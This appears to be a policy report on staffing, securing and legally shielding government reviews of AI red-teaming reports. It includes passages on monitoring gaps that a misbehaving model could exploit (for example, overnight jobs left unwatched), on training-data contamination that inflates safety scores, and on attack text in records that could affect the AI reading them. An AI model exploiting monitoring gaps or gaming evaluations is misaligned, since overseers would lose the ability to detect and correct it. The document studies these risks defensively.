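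Sixty reports a year is an average of 2.3 a fortnight. If they arrived at random, three or more would arrive in about two fortnights out of five, and five or more in about two fortnights a year. Reviewing five reports in a fortnight would take 750 hours, or 12.5 people. Real peaks could be worse, because companies sometimes time their releases to match each other's. A department that gave itself six weeks per report would need fewer people, since quiet fortnights would make up for busy ones, but more of the models would be on sale before it had finished reading their reports.

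A retest by two testers over five weeks takes 400 hours, more than two and a half times as long as reading the report. If one report in three leads to a retest, the department does 20 retests a year, which add 8,000 hours. This raises the total load from 9,000 to 17,000 hours and the staff needed from six people to more than 11. If one of the three reports in the busy fortnight needed an urgent retest, the department would have 850 hours of work, enough for 14 people.

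Reviewers also specialize, so a chemist with spare time cannot take over a backlog of hacking reports. If the department wants two people in each of five fields (machine learning, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and law), so that one can check the other's work or cover an absence, it needs ten people even in a year with few reports.

On these assumptions, 12 to 15 people could do the reading and a moderate amount of retesting. At $200,000 each, including equipment and overheads, 12 people would cost $2.4 million a year, or about a quarter of CAISI's budget. The AI Office probably has enough people in its safety unit to read the reports it receives, but it would struggle to also run its own evaluations and build a legal case against a large company in the same month.

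### Higher pay and easier hiring

The British experience suggests that a government can attract good researchers without matching AI companies' pay. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung joined it after working at OpenAI. Because the institute changed its pay, hiring speed and nationality rules together, nobody can tell which change mattered most.

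Raising the pay of 40 people in the safety unit by €100,000 each would cost €4 million a year. In July 2025, the Commission issued a €9 million tender for outside technical support, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. Higher pay might be better value, since employees stay and learn from one report to the next.

The difficulty in hiring AI experts is mostly institutional. EU pay scales are rigid, and a large exception for these experts would annoy the officials who work beside them. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argues that the Commission also needs to offer secure contracts. The posts planned for 2027 are contract positions.

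### Staff from AI companies

People who have red-teamed models for one developer are the best qualified to review another developer's red teaming. The AI Office has hired a few people with industry experience. Simon Möller, who has represented its safety unit, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left.

A government could get more qualified reviewers by secondment, in which an employee works for the government for a year or two and then goes back. This creates a conflict of interest. A reviewer on loan from one company would read about its competitors' unpublished weaknesses and methods, and would have a reason not to embarrass the company she would return to.

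Burns's case shows that governments can also be too suspicious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job at CAISI, but White House officials still worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. If giving up shares doesn't settle such worries, few people in the industry will risk taking a government job.

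Clear rules would help both sides. A department could require new staff to sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's reports for two years, and borrow people from universities instead of companies where it can. It could also ask reviewers to report later jobs. The European Commission's implementing regulation on AI Act proceedings has a similar rule for outside lawyers and experts who read confidential files for a company under investigation. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end.

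### Independent experts

Under Article 4 of the same regulation, the Commission can find outside evaluators in several ways. It can publish an open call and build a standing list from the applicants, then choose from that list later without another competition. It can also directly appoint members of its 60-person scientific panel, or buy the service through ordinary public procurement. The standing list is probably the most useful during a busy fortnight, because the Commission can do the slow checks in advance.

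Article 3 sets out those checks. The Commission must consider whether the expert has had recent contracts with an AI provider, shares owners, managers, staff or resources with one, or has worked for the Commission before. Experts must declare their interests, promise confidentiality and keep adequate security throughout the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt or whose security becomes inadequate.

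The rules require the Commission to consider these ties, but no particular tie automatically disqualifies an expert. This is sensible because a strict ban would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people. Christoph notes that the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. The Commission would still have to weigh each expert's ties before an appointment. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report under terms that let the company veto publication, and the Commission would have to consider that arrangement before appointing METR to evaluate an Anthropic model.

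Independent experts also cannot take over the routine reading. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint them to evaluate models, so permanent staff usually have to read the report first and decide that something is wrong.

The scientific panel could still reduce reviewers' workload by advising them. If each of its 60 members spent 30 hours a year answering reviewers' questions, that would add 1,800 hours, equal to a fifth of the reading time in the example. But the panel also supports national authorities in 27 countries, and its members have other jobs.

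### Sharing reviewers between agencies

Few departments need a full-time chemist to read AI reports, but several might need one between them. The AI Office already gets cybersecurity help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. California and New York could save even more by sharing a review team. If each state needed at least ten people to review full reports, two separate teams would cost twice as much as a joint one and, because the two laws are so similar, would read nearly the same filings.

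Countries can share methods more easily than staff. According to Christoph, the EU, the United States and several other governments belong to a network working on common ways to evaluate models and document the results. If companies described their tests the same way everywhere, reviewers would spend less time working out what a number meant.

Secrecy laws limit how much agencies can share, and shared staff can end up with unclear loyalties. For much of 2026, two White House officials helped run CAISI at the invitation of the commerce secretary, according to CNA. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving the three senior officials. When two agencies share reviewers, they should agree in writing who sets priorities and who signs the conclusions, so that the reviewers don't have to work this out during the busy fortnight.

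### Fees from developers

Medicines and nuclear regulators charge the companies they oversee for much of the cost of reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992. In the 2025 fiscal year it charged about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data, and such fees pay for around two-thirds of its work on human medicines. The European Medicines Agency gets about nine-tenths of its budget from fees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by law must recover most of its budget from fees, billed companies $318 an hour for its professional staff in 2025.

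At the nuclear regulator's rate, a 150-hour review of a red-teaming report would cost a developer about $48,000. Adding a 400-hour retest would raise the cost to about $175,000, or 4% of the drug fee. All 60 reviews and 20 retests in the example would cost about $5.4 million a year. For a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, its share would be a negligible expense.

New York has adopted a law that makes large developers share its office's operating costs. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

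One common objection is that regulators become too friendly with the companies that pay them. The American drug fees come with agreed deadlines, and the agency aims to decide most standard applications within about ten months of accepting them. Companies gain from faster decisions, but critics worry that the deadlines push reviewers to approve drugs too soon. An AI department that cannot withhold approval faces less of this pressure, though companies could still ask for lighter reviews when negotiating the fee.

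Having so few payers is also risky. If only ten companies pay and one stops releasing models in the region, the office loses a tenth of its money but still has most of its work. New York's method works better here than a charge per report because the remaining companies cover the costs. It also gives companies no reason to submit fewer reports.

Fees from developers cannot speed up hiring or change citizenship rules or pay scales. The AI Office could collect €50 million in fees and still lose candidates because hiring takes too long.

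### AI-assisted reading

Software can speed up reading the records more than any other part of the job. Companies already use AI models to grade red-teaming results, and a department could use one to search a company's records for conversations that look dangerous.

Published error rates for software that screens red-teaming conversations are hard to find. Suppose a company sends 10,000 conversations, 50 of which show a serious weakness, and the software finds 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 45 serious conversations and about 500 harmless ones. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 45 hours to read the flagged conversations, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000.

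The software would miss five serious conversations. If they resemble the 45 it finds, the reviewers lose little. But it might miss them because they use an unfamiliar attack, which is what a department most wants to know about.

Officials can read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag, but this is a weak check. If they read 300 and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged conversations are serious, but 1% of 9,455 is about 95 conversations. The sample would detect software that fails badly but not software that misses five rare cases.

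The grader's errors may also vary from one model to another. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the same grader gave two equally vulnerable models quite different scores. A department that ranked companies by the number of flagged conversations could therefore investigate the wrong one. If the developer's own grader is a similar model, both graders may miss the same conversations, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

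Red-teaming records are also risky to give to an AI model, because they are full of text written to make AI models misbehave, and an old attack might work on the model reading it. The department should therefore not let the model send messages or change files. It should also run the model on its own computers, because otherwise every query would send sensitive findings outside the department. If the best available model comes from a company under review, that company's product would be helping to judge the company and its rivals.

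With these precautions, AI is still worth using to sort and search. If it cut the average review from 150 hours to 90, the yearly reading would fall from 9,000 hours to 5,400, or less than four people's work. The 8,000 hours of retesting, the questions to companies and the need for ten specialists would still remain.

### Whether the duty should wait for the staff

A critic could reasonably say that no government should require full reports until it has the people to read them. Unread reports can still leak, and they give the public the false impression that someone is checking. The US Commerce Department collected results in 2024 while it was still asking how to store them.

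The evidence is mixed on whether departments hire only once a law gives them work to do, as supporters of an early duty often argue. The AI Office grew because it had an Act to enforce, but the UK institute grew faster and larger without one. A government that wants capable staff can evidently hire them before passing a law.

A stronger reply is that people learn to review reports by reviewing them, and that waiting could go on indefinitely. If Europe had waited for the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends, it might not have received its first report until 2030. If the duty began only when the department was ready, a government that disliked the duty could also block it by not hiring anyone.

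The duty can instead start small and grow as the department hires staff. Touzet argues that the AI Office should concentrate its limited resources on the few companies that develop the most capable models. If four companies sent six reports each, the yearly reading in the example would fall to 3,600 hours, or fewer than three people's work, although the department would still need outside help to cover every specialism. Companies could send a short opening section and samples, as they largely do under the European Code, and keep the remaining records until an official asks for them, so the department would hold fewer unread dangerous files.

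The law could set a fixed starting date and fund reviewers a year earlier. It could also require the department to publish each year how many reports it received and how many it finished reviewing. Neither number would help an attacker. A department that received 60 reports and reviewed 20 would have to explain to the legislature that funds it why it had not reviewed the other 40.

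## Which findings are sensitive and how to handle them

A department that collects full reports from several developers holds working attacks on AI models, lists of unfixed weaknesses and rival companies' commercial secrets. If someone stole them, collecting the reports could do more harm than good, and the duty to submit them would fail the last of the four conditions. In 2024 intruders broke into two American agencies that held comparable files on banks and chemical plants. But much of a red-teaming report is harmless, and the rest varies in who could misuse it and for how long.

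### Kinds of sensitive finding

A finding is sensitive if its disclosure could help an attacker, harm the developer commercially or damage national security. The table sorts such findings by the harm disclosure would do. Several examples come from Heron, the invented model.

| Kind of finding | Example | Keep it from | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help towards weapons or attacks | A conversation in which Heron explains a working break-in | The public, other states, AI systems, and officials who don't need the details | Users install a repair; indefinitely for biological and chemical weapons |
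| Unfixed weaknesses | Heron's filter does not cover business customers | The public, and rivals unless their models share the weakness | A thorough retest shows that the fix works |
| The developer's own security | Which employees can copy the weights | The public, rivals, most of the developer's staff, and the AI models it uses | The company replaces the arrangement |
| Trade secrets | How the filter works | Rivals, and other states that might help them | The information loses its commercial value |
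| Test questions | A testing institute's private questions about viruses | Developers, and any text that could end up in training data | The institute retires the test |
| Classified material | Answers about the design of nuclear weapons | Anyone without a clearance and a reason to read it, including other agencies | The government declassifies it |

Most officials can do their work without the most dangerous material. To decide whether Heron's developer needs better safeguards, they need to know that the model gave correct instructions for a dangerous step, but only the specialist who checks the rating needs to read those instructions. Software flaws lose most of their value to attackers once users install the fix, but a method for growing a pathogen will work as well in twenty years as it does today.

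Employees are often the people best placed to misuse information about a developer's security. Delaney and colleagues warn that a malicious employee could exploit details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, which are authorised break-ins to their own networks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators can create a security risk by learning how a company's defences fit together, even without access to the model.

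Delaney and colleagues also want companies redacting a public summary to consider whether a misbehaving AI model might read it. Models learn from public web pages, so a published sentence about what monitoring software misses could reach a model that the software is supposed to watch. The researchers think it is generally easier to control what AI systems read, so this danger is probably smaller than that of a leak to criminals.

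Companies have an incentive to call too much of a report a trade secret. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation on AI Act proceedings handles this well. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its claims document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, considered that too short when many documents are in dispute.

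Testing institutes have to keep their questions secret even from developers, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) warns that even newly written questions can overlap with text already on the web. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

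Leaked test questions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model complies with 30% of dangerous requests. If it learns to refuse half of the requests in the leaked test and treats the other half as before, its compliance rate on that test will fall to 15%. Its answers to criminals who word their requests differently will not have changed.

Governments sometimes keep their own procedures secret as well. According to Gizmodo, the June 2026 order that set up the American review scheme called for a classified framework. Only a select group has seen it, so other developers cannot tell how reviewers would handle their findings.

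### Three hard cases

Suppose Heron's developer has fixed the weakness. It may no longer be dangerous in Heron, but other companies' models may also fail to refuse a request that is spread over a long conversation. Publishing the technique would expose those companies' customers, but if the developer told nobody, the other companies might not find the weakness until criminals did.

The department could describe the technique to every developer, but there are so few developers that they could probably guess where it came from. It would be better for a testing institute to try the technique on the other models and contact only the companies whose models fail. The developer could then publish a general description after, say, 90 days, counted from a retest more convincing than Heron's.

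Even a test that found no danger can produce sensitive information. The company can usually publish the result and the number of attempts at once, but it should keep the questions secret if anyone wants to use them again. A list of failed attacks could also save criminals time and show them what the testers did not try. Heron's list, for example, would show that the specialists retested only in English. In a few fields, even a wrong answer is sensitive. If a model makes a mistake about the design of a nuclear weapon, a report that identifies the mistake reveals something about the correct design.

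The hardest case is a gap in a developer's internal monitoring. Suppose the software that watches a company's AI agents skips jobs that run overnight. An outside criminal could do little with this information, but a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model could use it. The company should therefore tell only the people who will repair the gap, and the department should withhold the description from most of its own reviewers.

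A reviewer can tell the public that a problem exists without revealing what it is. METR did this when it said that unpublished examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Once the company has fixed the problem, it could publish a short account of it. The detailed record might still show how the rest of the monitoring works, so it should stay confidential for longer.

### Two break-ins at government agencies

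In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, told Congress that an intruder had read emails of its executives and other employees (OCC, 2025). Some of the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the agency uses in its examinations. According to WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress*, the hackers had access to more than 100 email accounts and roughly 150,000 emails from May 2024 to February 2025.

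The intruder used a service account, a login for automated software, that had administrator privileges. Microsoft's security staff noticed its unusual behaviour on 11 February 2025, and the agency disabled it the next day. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC listed the changes it had made or started:

- it reset all the passwords and other credentials for its Microsoft systems;
- it tightened the security settings of its email to match federal requirements;
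- it supervised the contractors who ran the email system more closely;
- it hired outside investigators to check the separate systems that banks use to send it files.

The agency's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised to hold people accountable for any missed internal warnings.

The investigators found no sign of the intruder elsewhere in the agency's systems. The stolen information was in the mailboxes of people who had legitimate reasons to discuss it. A department that stored Heron's report in a secure system and then discussed the gap for business customers by email would repeat the mistake.

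The other break-in was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job includes protecting other organizations' networks. Chemical plants used one of its online systems to report their security measures and stocks of dangerous chemicals. In January 2024 an intruder exploited an internet-facing device made by Ivanti and installed a program on it that could run commands. The intruder returned to the program several times over two days.

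The system held assessments of each plant's vulnerabilities and plans for dealing with them. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, these documents could include the location of security features and the types of fences, locks, alarms and computer defences, which makes them a close equivalent of a red-teaming report. The system also held personal details of workers and visitors whom the government had checked for links to terrorism.

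CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any data or got beyond the Ivanti device. The agency had encrypted all the information in the system and kept the keys where the intruder's type of access couldn't reach them. It took the system offline, advised users to change any reused passwords, and offered 18 months of identity protection to people who had gone through the terrorism checks since December 2015.

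The encryption may have prevented a disaster. It would have helped the OCC less, because the intruder there had an account that could open the mailboxes. Departments need to encrypt their files and limit what each account can open.

The OCC and CISA were both slow to tell the affected companies. The OCC gave public notice within about two weeks of discovering the intrusion, but it didn't write to bank chief executives until two months after the discovery. CISA (2024) wrote to chemical companies on 20 June, almost five months after the break-in. A developer could fix some of the weaknesses on a stolen list within a day if it knew about the theft. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a department that loses developers' files should have to tell them within the same 72 hours.

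As far as the public record shows, nobody has traced an attack on a bank or chemical plant to either break-in. That is only mildly reassuring, because attacks are hard to trace to a stolen file. Red-teaming reports may also tempt thieves more than plant security files do, because a thief can try out an AI model's weakness from home but has to go to the plant to exploit a weak fence.

### Handling measures and what they cost

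Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for defences against a developer's own staff. The annex could also hold other dangerous details, such as working attacks and unfixed weaknesses. An annex keeps such details from readers who need only the main report, but it may also cause reviewers to miss connections. For example, if the gap for business customers appears only in Heron's annex, the lawyer who could say whether it breaks the law may never hear of it. To prevent this, the main report could include a one-line description of every item in the annex.

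Companies might also use an annex to hide embarrassing findings from most reviewers, so the department should be able to move items from the annex into the main report. Delaney and colleagues think companies should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with the proper legal authority solely because it is confidential.

Restricting access to a list of named readers limits how many people could leak a finding by mistake. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of causing a leak, for example by falling for a fake login page. With five readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%. With 50 readers, it is about 39%. Short lists cause delays when a chemist is ill or an unexpected question comes up, so each list should include a substitute for every specialist.

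The European regulation already uses lists of approved readers when a company facing a fine wants to see the evidence. The company names outside lawyers and technical experts in advance, and only they may read the unredacted files, which can include other companies' documents. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. CCIA Europe considered the draft version of these safeguards too weak to protect source code and trade secrets.

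Encryption protects a report on its way to the department and, if the department stores the keys separately, in its files too. It takes reviewers little time. The Commission's regulation requires digital submission with a qualified electronic signature, which proves who sent a file and that nobody has changed it but does not hide the contents. The regulation leaves the technical specifications for transmission to the Commission.

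Under the same article, the Commission treats a file as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". A record of Heron helping with a break-in might include working malicious code, which a virus scanner could reject. The Commission would then have to tell the developer and give it a chance to correct the problem. The Commission and the developer could avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand on a way to send dangerous files, such as a sealed archive that officials open on an isolated computer.

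If reviewers read a report on the developer's premises or servers, the department has no copy to lose. This is probably the best protection against thefts like the one at the OCC, but it makes reviewing harder. The 45 hours of flagged conversations in the earlier example would take more than a week to read at the developer's office. The reviewers could not use their own software, and the company could see which pages interested them. The company might also alter the records later. *LLM Olympiad* suggests a solution to a similar problem with sealed tests. The organisers publish a file's fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the contents and changes if anyone edits them. A department could keep a fingerprint of each developer's records and check the records against it on each return visit.

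The European regulation allows the Commission to show some documents only on government premises. This reduces copying without letting the developer watch the reviewers, but the department still has to store the files, and outside experts have to travel.

Access logs record who opened which file and when. They deter curious employees and help investigators after a theft. The OCC could identify which mailboxes and messages its intruder opened, presumably because its systems kept such records. But the intrusion lasted about nine months before Microsoft noticed it, so someone has to read the logs. Software can do much of that work, for example by alerting a supervisor when one account opens a hundred reports in an evening.

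Deletion dates limit how much a thief can take at once. The CISA letter went to companies that had submitted information between June 2007 and July 2023, so some of the files at risk were probably more than 16 years old. Red-teaming records go out of date faster because developers often replace their models. But officials need old reports to see trends and investigate accidents. The Commission has five years to fine a company for a violation, and certain steps in an investigation can extend this to ten.

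A department could delete its copies of the most dangerous conversations once it has finished the review and any legal case, and keep its conclusions and the fingerprint. Signatories of the European Code keep their own description of the tests for ten years anyway. Outside experts also need deadlines for deleting their copies. CCIA Europe asked for strict deletion requirements when an expert's contract ends, but the final regulation does not include them in its rules for experts.

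Finally, a department can keep sensitive findings away from AI tools on other companies' servers, where the text might end up in training data. In the earlier example, a complete ban on AI tools would add 3,600 hours of work a year, more than two people's work. A department could instead use AI tools freely on the main reports and use only a model on its own isolated computers for the annexes.

If officials applied every measure to every page, they would probably never finish a review before release. The strictest measures, such as reading on the premises, make sense only for an annex that a few people need. Encryption, access logs and a ban on discussing findings by ordinary email are easy enough to apply to everything.

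### Whether developers may log the Commission's tests

When the Commission tests a model itself, it also has information to protect. Article 2 of the July 2026 regulation allows it to make a developer switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The March draft would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" such logging, according to PPC Land (2026). The final version only lets it have the logging disabled.

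In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, arguing that developers could watch the Commission's tests and adapt their models' behaviour. If Heron's developer saw evaluators trying long conversations through a business customer's software, it could extend the filter the same day. The Commission would then find no weakness and might never learn how long customers had been exposed. The developer could also take the Commission's test questions from its logs and train on them.

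CCIA Europe asked the Commission to remove the power and proposed confidentiality promises and controlled test environments instead. It pointed out that Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks, and that they need logs to do so. Data protection, cybersecurity and financial regulators may also require logs.

Both concerns are reasonable, and how serious each one is depends on the kind of access. If an evaluator can reach the model's weights while logging is off, a thief who steals that evaluator's password might copy the model without the company noticing. When evaluators only send questions and read answers, there is much less to steal, and the bigger problem is that the developer can watch and adapt.

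A company mostly needs to know who connected, when, and how much data left its systems, while the Commission mostly needs to hide what its evaluators typed. In many evaluations, the company could keep the security records but stop recording questions and answers. An independent body could also hold the complete logs until the evaluation ended. The regulation's phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room for such arrangements, and the Commission should use them in most cases.

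Hardware may eventually settle part of the dispute. Trask and colleagues describe a November 2026 pilot with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. In a test of this kind:

1. the developer and the tester check the fingerprint, to make sure the enclave is running the software they agreed on;
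2. the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted;
3. each approves the code that the other wants to run, and parts of the code can stay hidden if they can call only approved functions that send nothing out;
4. the enclave runs the test, gives the results to whoever the two parties have chosen, and shuts down.

The pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unused questions from a private set about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content. The method adds less than 5% to the computing work, and legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the extra computing.

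The tester still has to trust the developer to some extent. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them, but in the pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. The Commission could reduce these problems by using another company's cloud. Larger models would need many connected machines, which the researchers have not yet tried.

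The pilot also ran fixed sets of questions. An enclave that runs only agreed code would hinder red teamers, who change their approach after every answer, and the Commission's evaluators, who may want to inspect the model's internal state. For a private set of virology questions, though, it would give the Commission and the developer most of what they want without a dispute over logs.

### Sharing with other governments

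In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Koopman (2026) reports in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with allies, and called this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

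Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as a first for an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Koopman thinks Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the company said only that access was initially limited to American organisations.

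The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that companies could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed it the next day. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

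The American concern had some basis. An unreleased model with its safeguards off is a powerful hacking tool, and every additional government that holds one is another possible source of a leak. The same is true of a report that contains working attacks. Another country's intelligence service might also prefer exploiting a software flaw to warning anyone about it.

Allies' testers also find weaknesses, as the British institute did in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Model failures also harm other countries. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission. If a testing department in Washington had known that a model might do this, Australian officials would have had good reason to want a warning.

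The request was about access to models. It would have worked differently for reports under European law, because the Code of Practice allows redactions from the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require them, and a White House request is not a law. The British institute had no such protection because developers work with it voluntarily.

Governments that receive reports are limited in what they can pass on. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. Without one, the AI Office could not forward Heron's annex to British regulators, even if British companies were at risk. It could ask the developer to send the annex directly, or give the regulators a general warning that leaves out the developer's secrets. Governments can share test methods more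 freely, but they have to protect the questions, since a leak in one country would spoil the test in all of them.

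## Protecting reports under disclosure law

A red-teaming report can also leave a department's files lawfully, because journalists, courts, legislators and companies under investigation can ask for government documents, and officials sometimes have to hand them over. American, British and European law protects from disclosure nearly everything in a report that would help an attacker. The same rules can also keep officials' own careless or politically awkward work secret, and few safeguards exist against that.

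### Who can ask for a report

Under a freedom-of-information law, a reporter or a rival developer can request a government record without giving a reason. Officials must release it unless an exemption applies.

Reports are harder to protect in lawsuits. If a hospital blames a break-in on Heron, the invented model, and sues its developer, the hospital could demand the developer's copy of the report, and the department's secrecy rules probably wouldn't stop it. A judge can order the hospital's lawyers to keep the report confidential, but evidence used at trial often becomes public.

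Legislators can see more than the public can. The American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives officials no authority to withhold information from Congress, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Members also have constitutional immunity for what they reveal in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee hearing to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the public record.

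A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include other companies' reports. European law has the most detailed rules on this.

### American federal law

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them could apply to a red-teaming report.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. Lower courts had usually required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance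 of privacy. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

A full report would easily meet the majority's test, since developers keep these records private and a department can promise to do the same. But a 2016 amendment to FOIA generally requires agencies to show that they can foresee harm from a release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York applied this to Exemption 4 and looked for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Heron's developer could say that competitors would copy its filter. It would have more trouble explaining how the number of attempts in its retest could help a competitor, and embarrassment probably isn't enough.

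Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. That statute must either leave officials no choice about withholding the records or set particular criteria for withholding them. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. A new law that requires reports could therefore lack this protection if its drafters omit the citation.

The citation rule doesn't apply to the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department used to collect the 2024 reports, because the act dates from 1950. Its secrecy clause bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president considers confidential, or for which the company has requested confidential treatment, unless the president decides that secrecy is against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully violates this clause can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A court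 would probably accept the clause under Exemption 3, because it gives the president a definite test to apply.

For a developer, this clause is better than Exemption 4 because a request for confidential treatment can cover the whole report, including the harmless pages. But it protects only what the government collects under that Act, so companies that now share results voluntarily have to rely on other exemptions.

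Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations, including drafts. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let two wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions even though the agencies never issued later ones on that proposal. If an official drafted a harsh assessment of Heron and her superiors dropped it, the department could probably refuse to release the draft. This protection for deliberations lasts 25 years.

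### California and New York

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of documents from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes largely the same approach. Even without a special clause, New York agencies can withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would seriously injure a company's competitive position.

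Despite California's exemption, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but they must first seriously consider trade secrets and security. A federal agency that received a report would have to apply FOIA to it.

### A request the White House refused

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, has tested how far federal exemptions reach. On 7 August 2026 it asked four agencies for the text of the White House's framework for reviewing new models, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It asked for fast treatment because the value of the records was "measured in weeks", according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for an index of anything withheld. Courts have required such indexes since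 *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), because a requester can't challenge the withholding of a document without knowing that it exists.

The agencies produced nothing, and on 1 September the group sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress. The scheme is formally voluntary, so that claim may overstate the government's power, but outsiders cannot check without its text. A White House spokesperson said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

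In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5;
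- a draft executive order on AI security, also seven pages long, withheld under Exemption 5;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming "trusted partners" with early access to a model, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it. Exemption 4 fits the customer names reasonably well, because they came from confidential lists that companies had submitted. Exemption 1 is more surprising because it applies only to classified information, which implies that the government sent classified messages to company staff. Some of the staff may have clearances, but a judge might want an explanation. As far as the public record shows, no court had ruled on any of these claims by early December.

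These records mostly concern the government's own rules, and a request for a company's red-teaming attacks would be even weaker. If officials can withhold an entire seven-page framework, developers have little reason to fear that a reporter will get Heron's 18 successful conversations.

Secrecy about the rules can also weaken the reviews. Companies that the White House did not brief may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

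### British law

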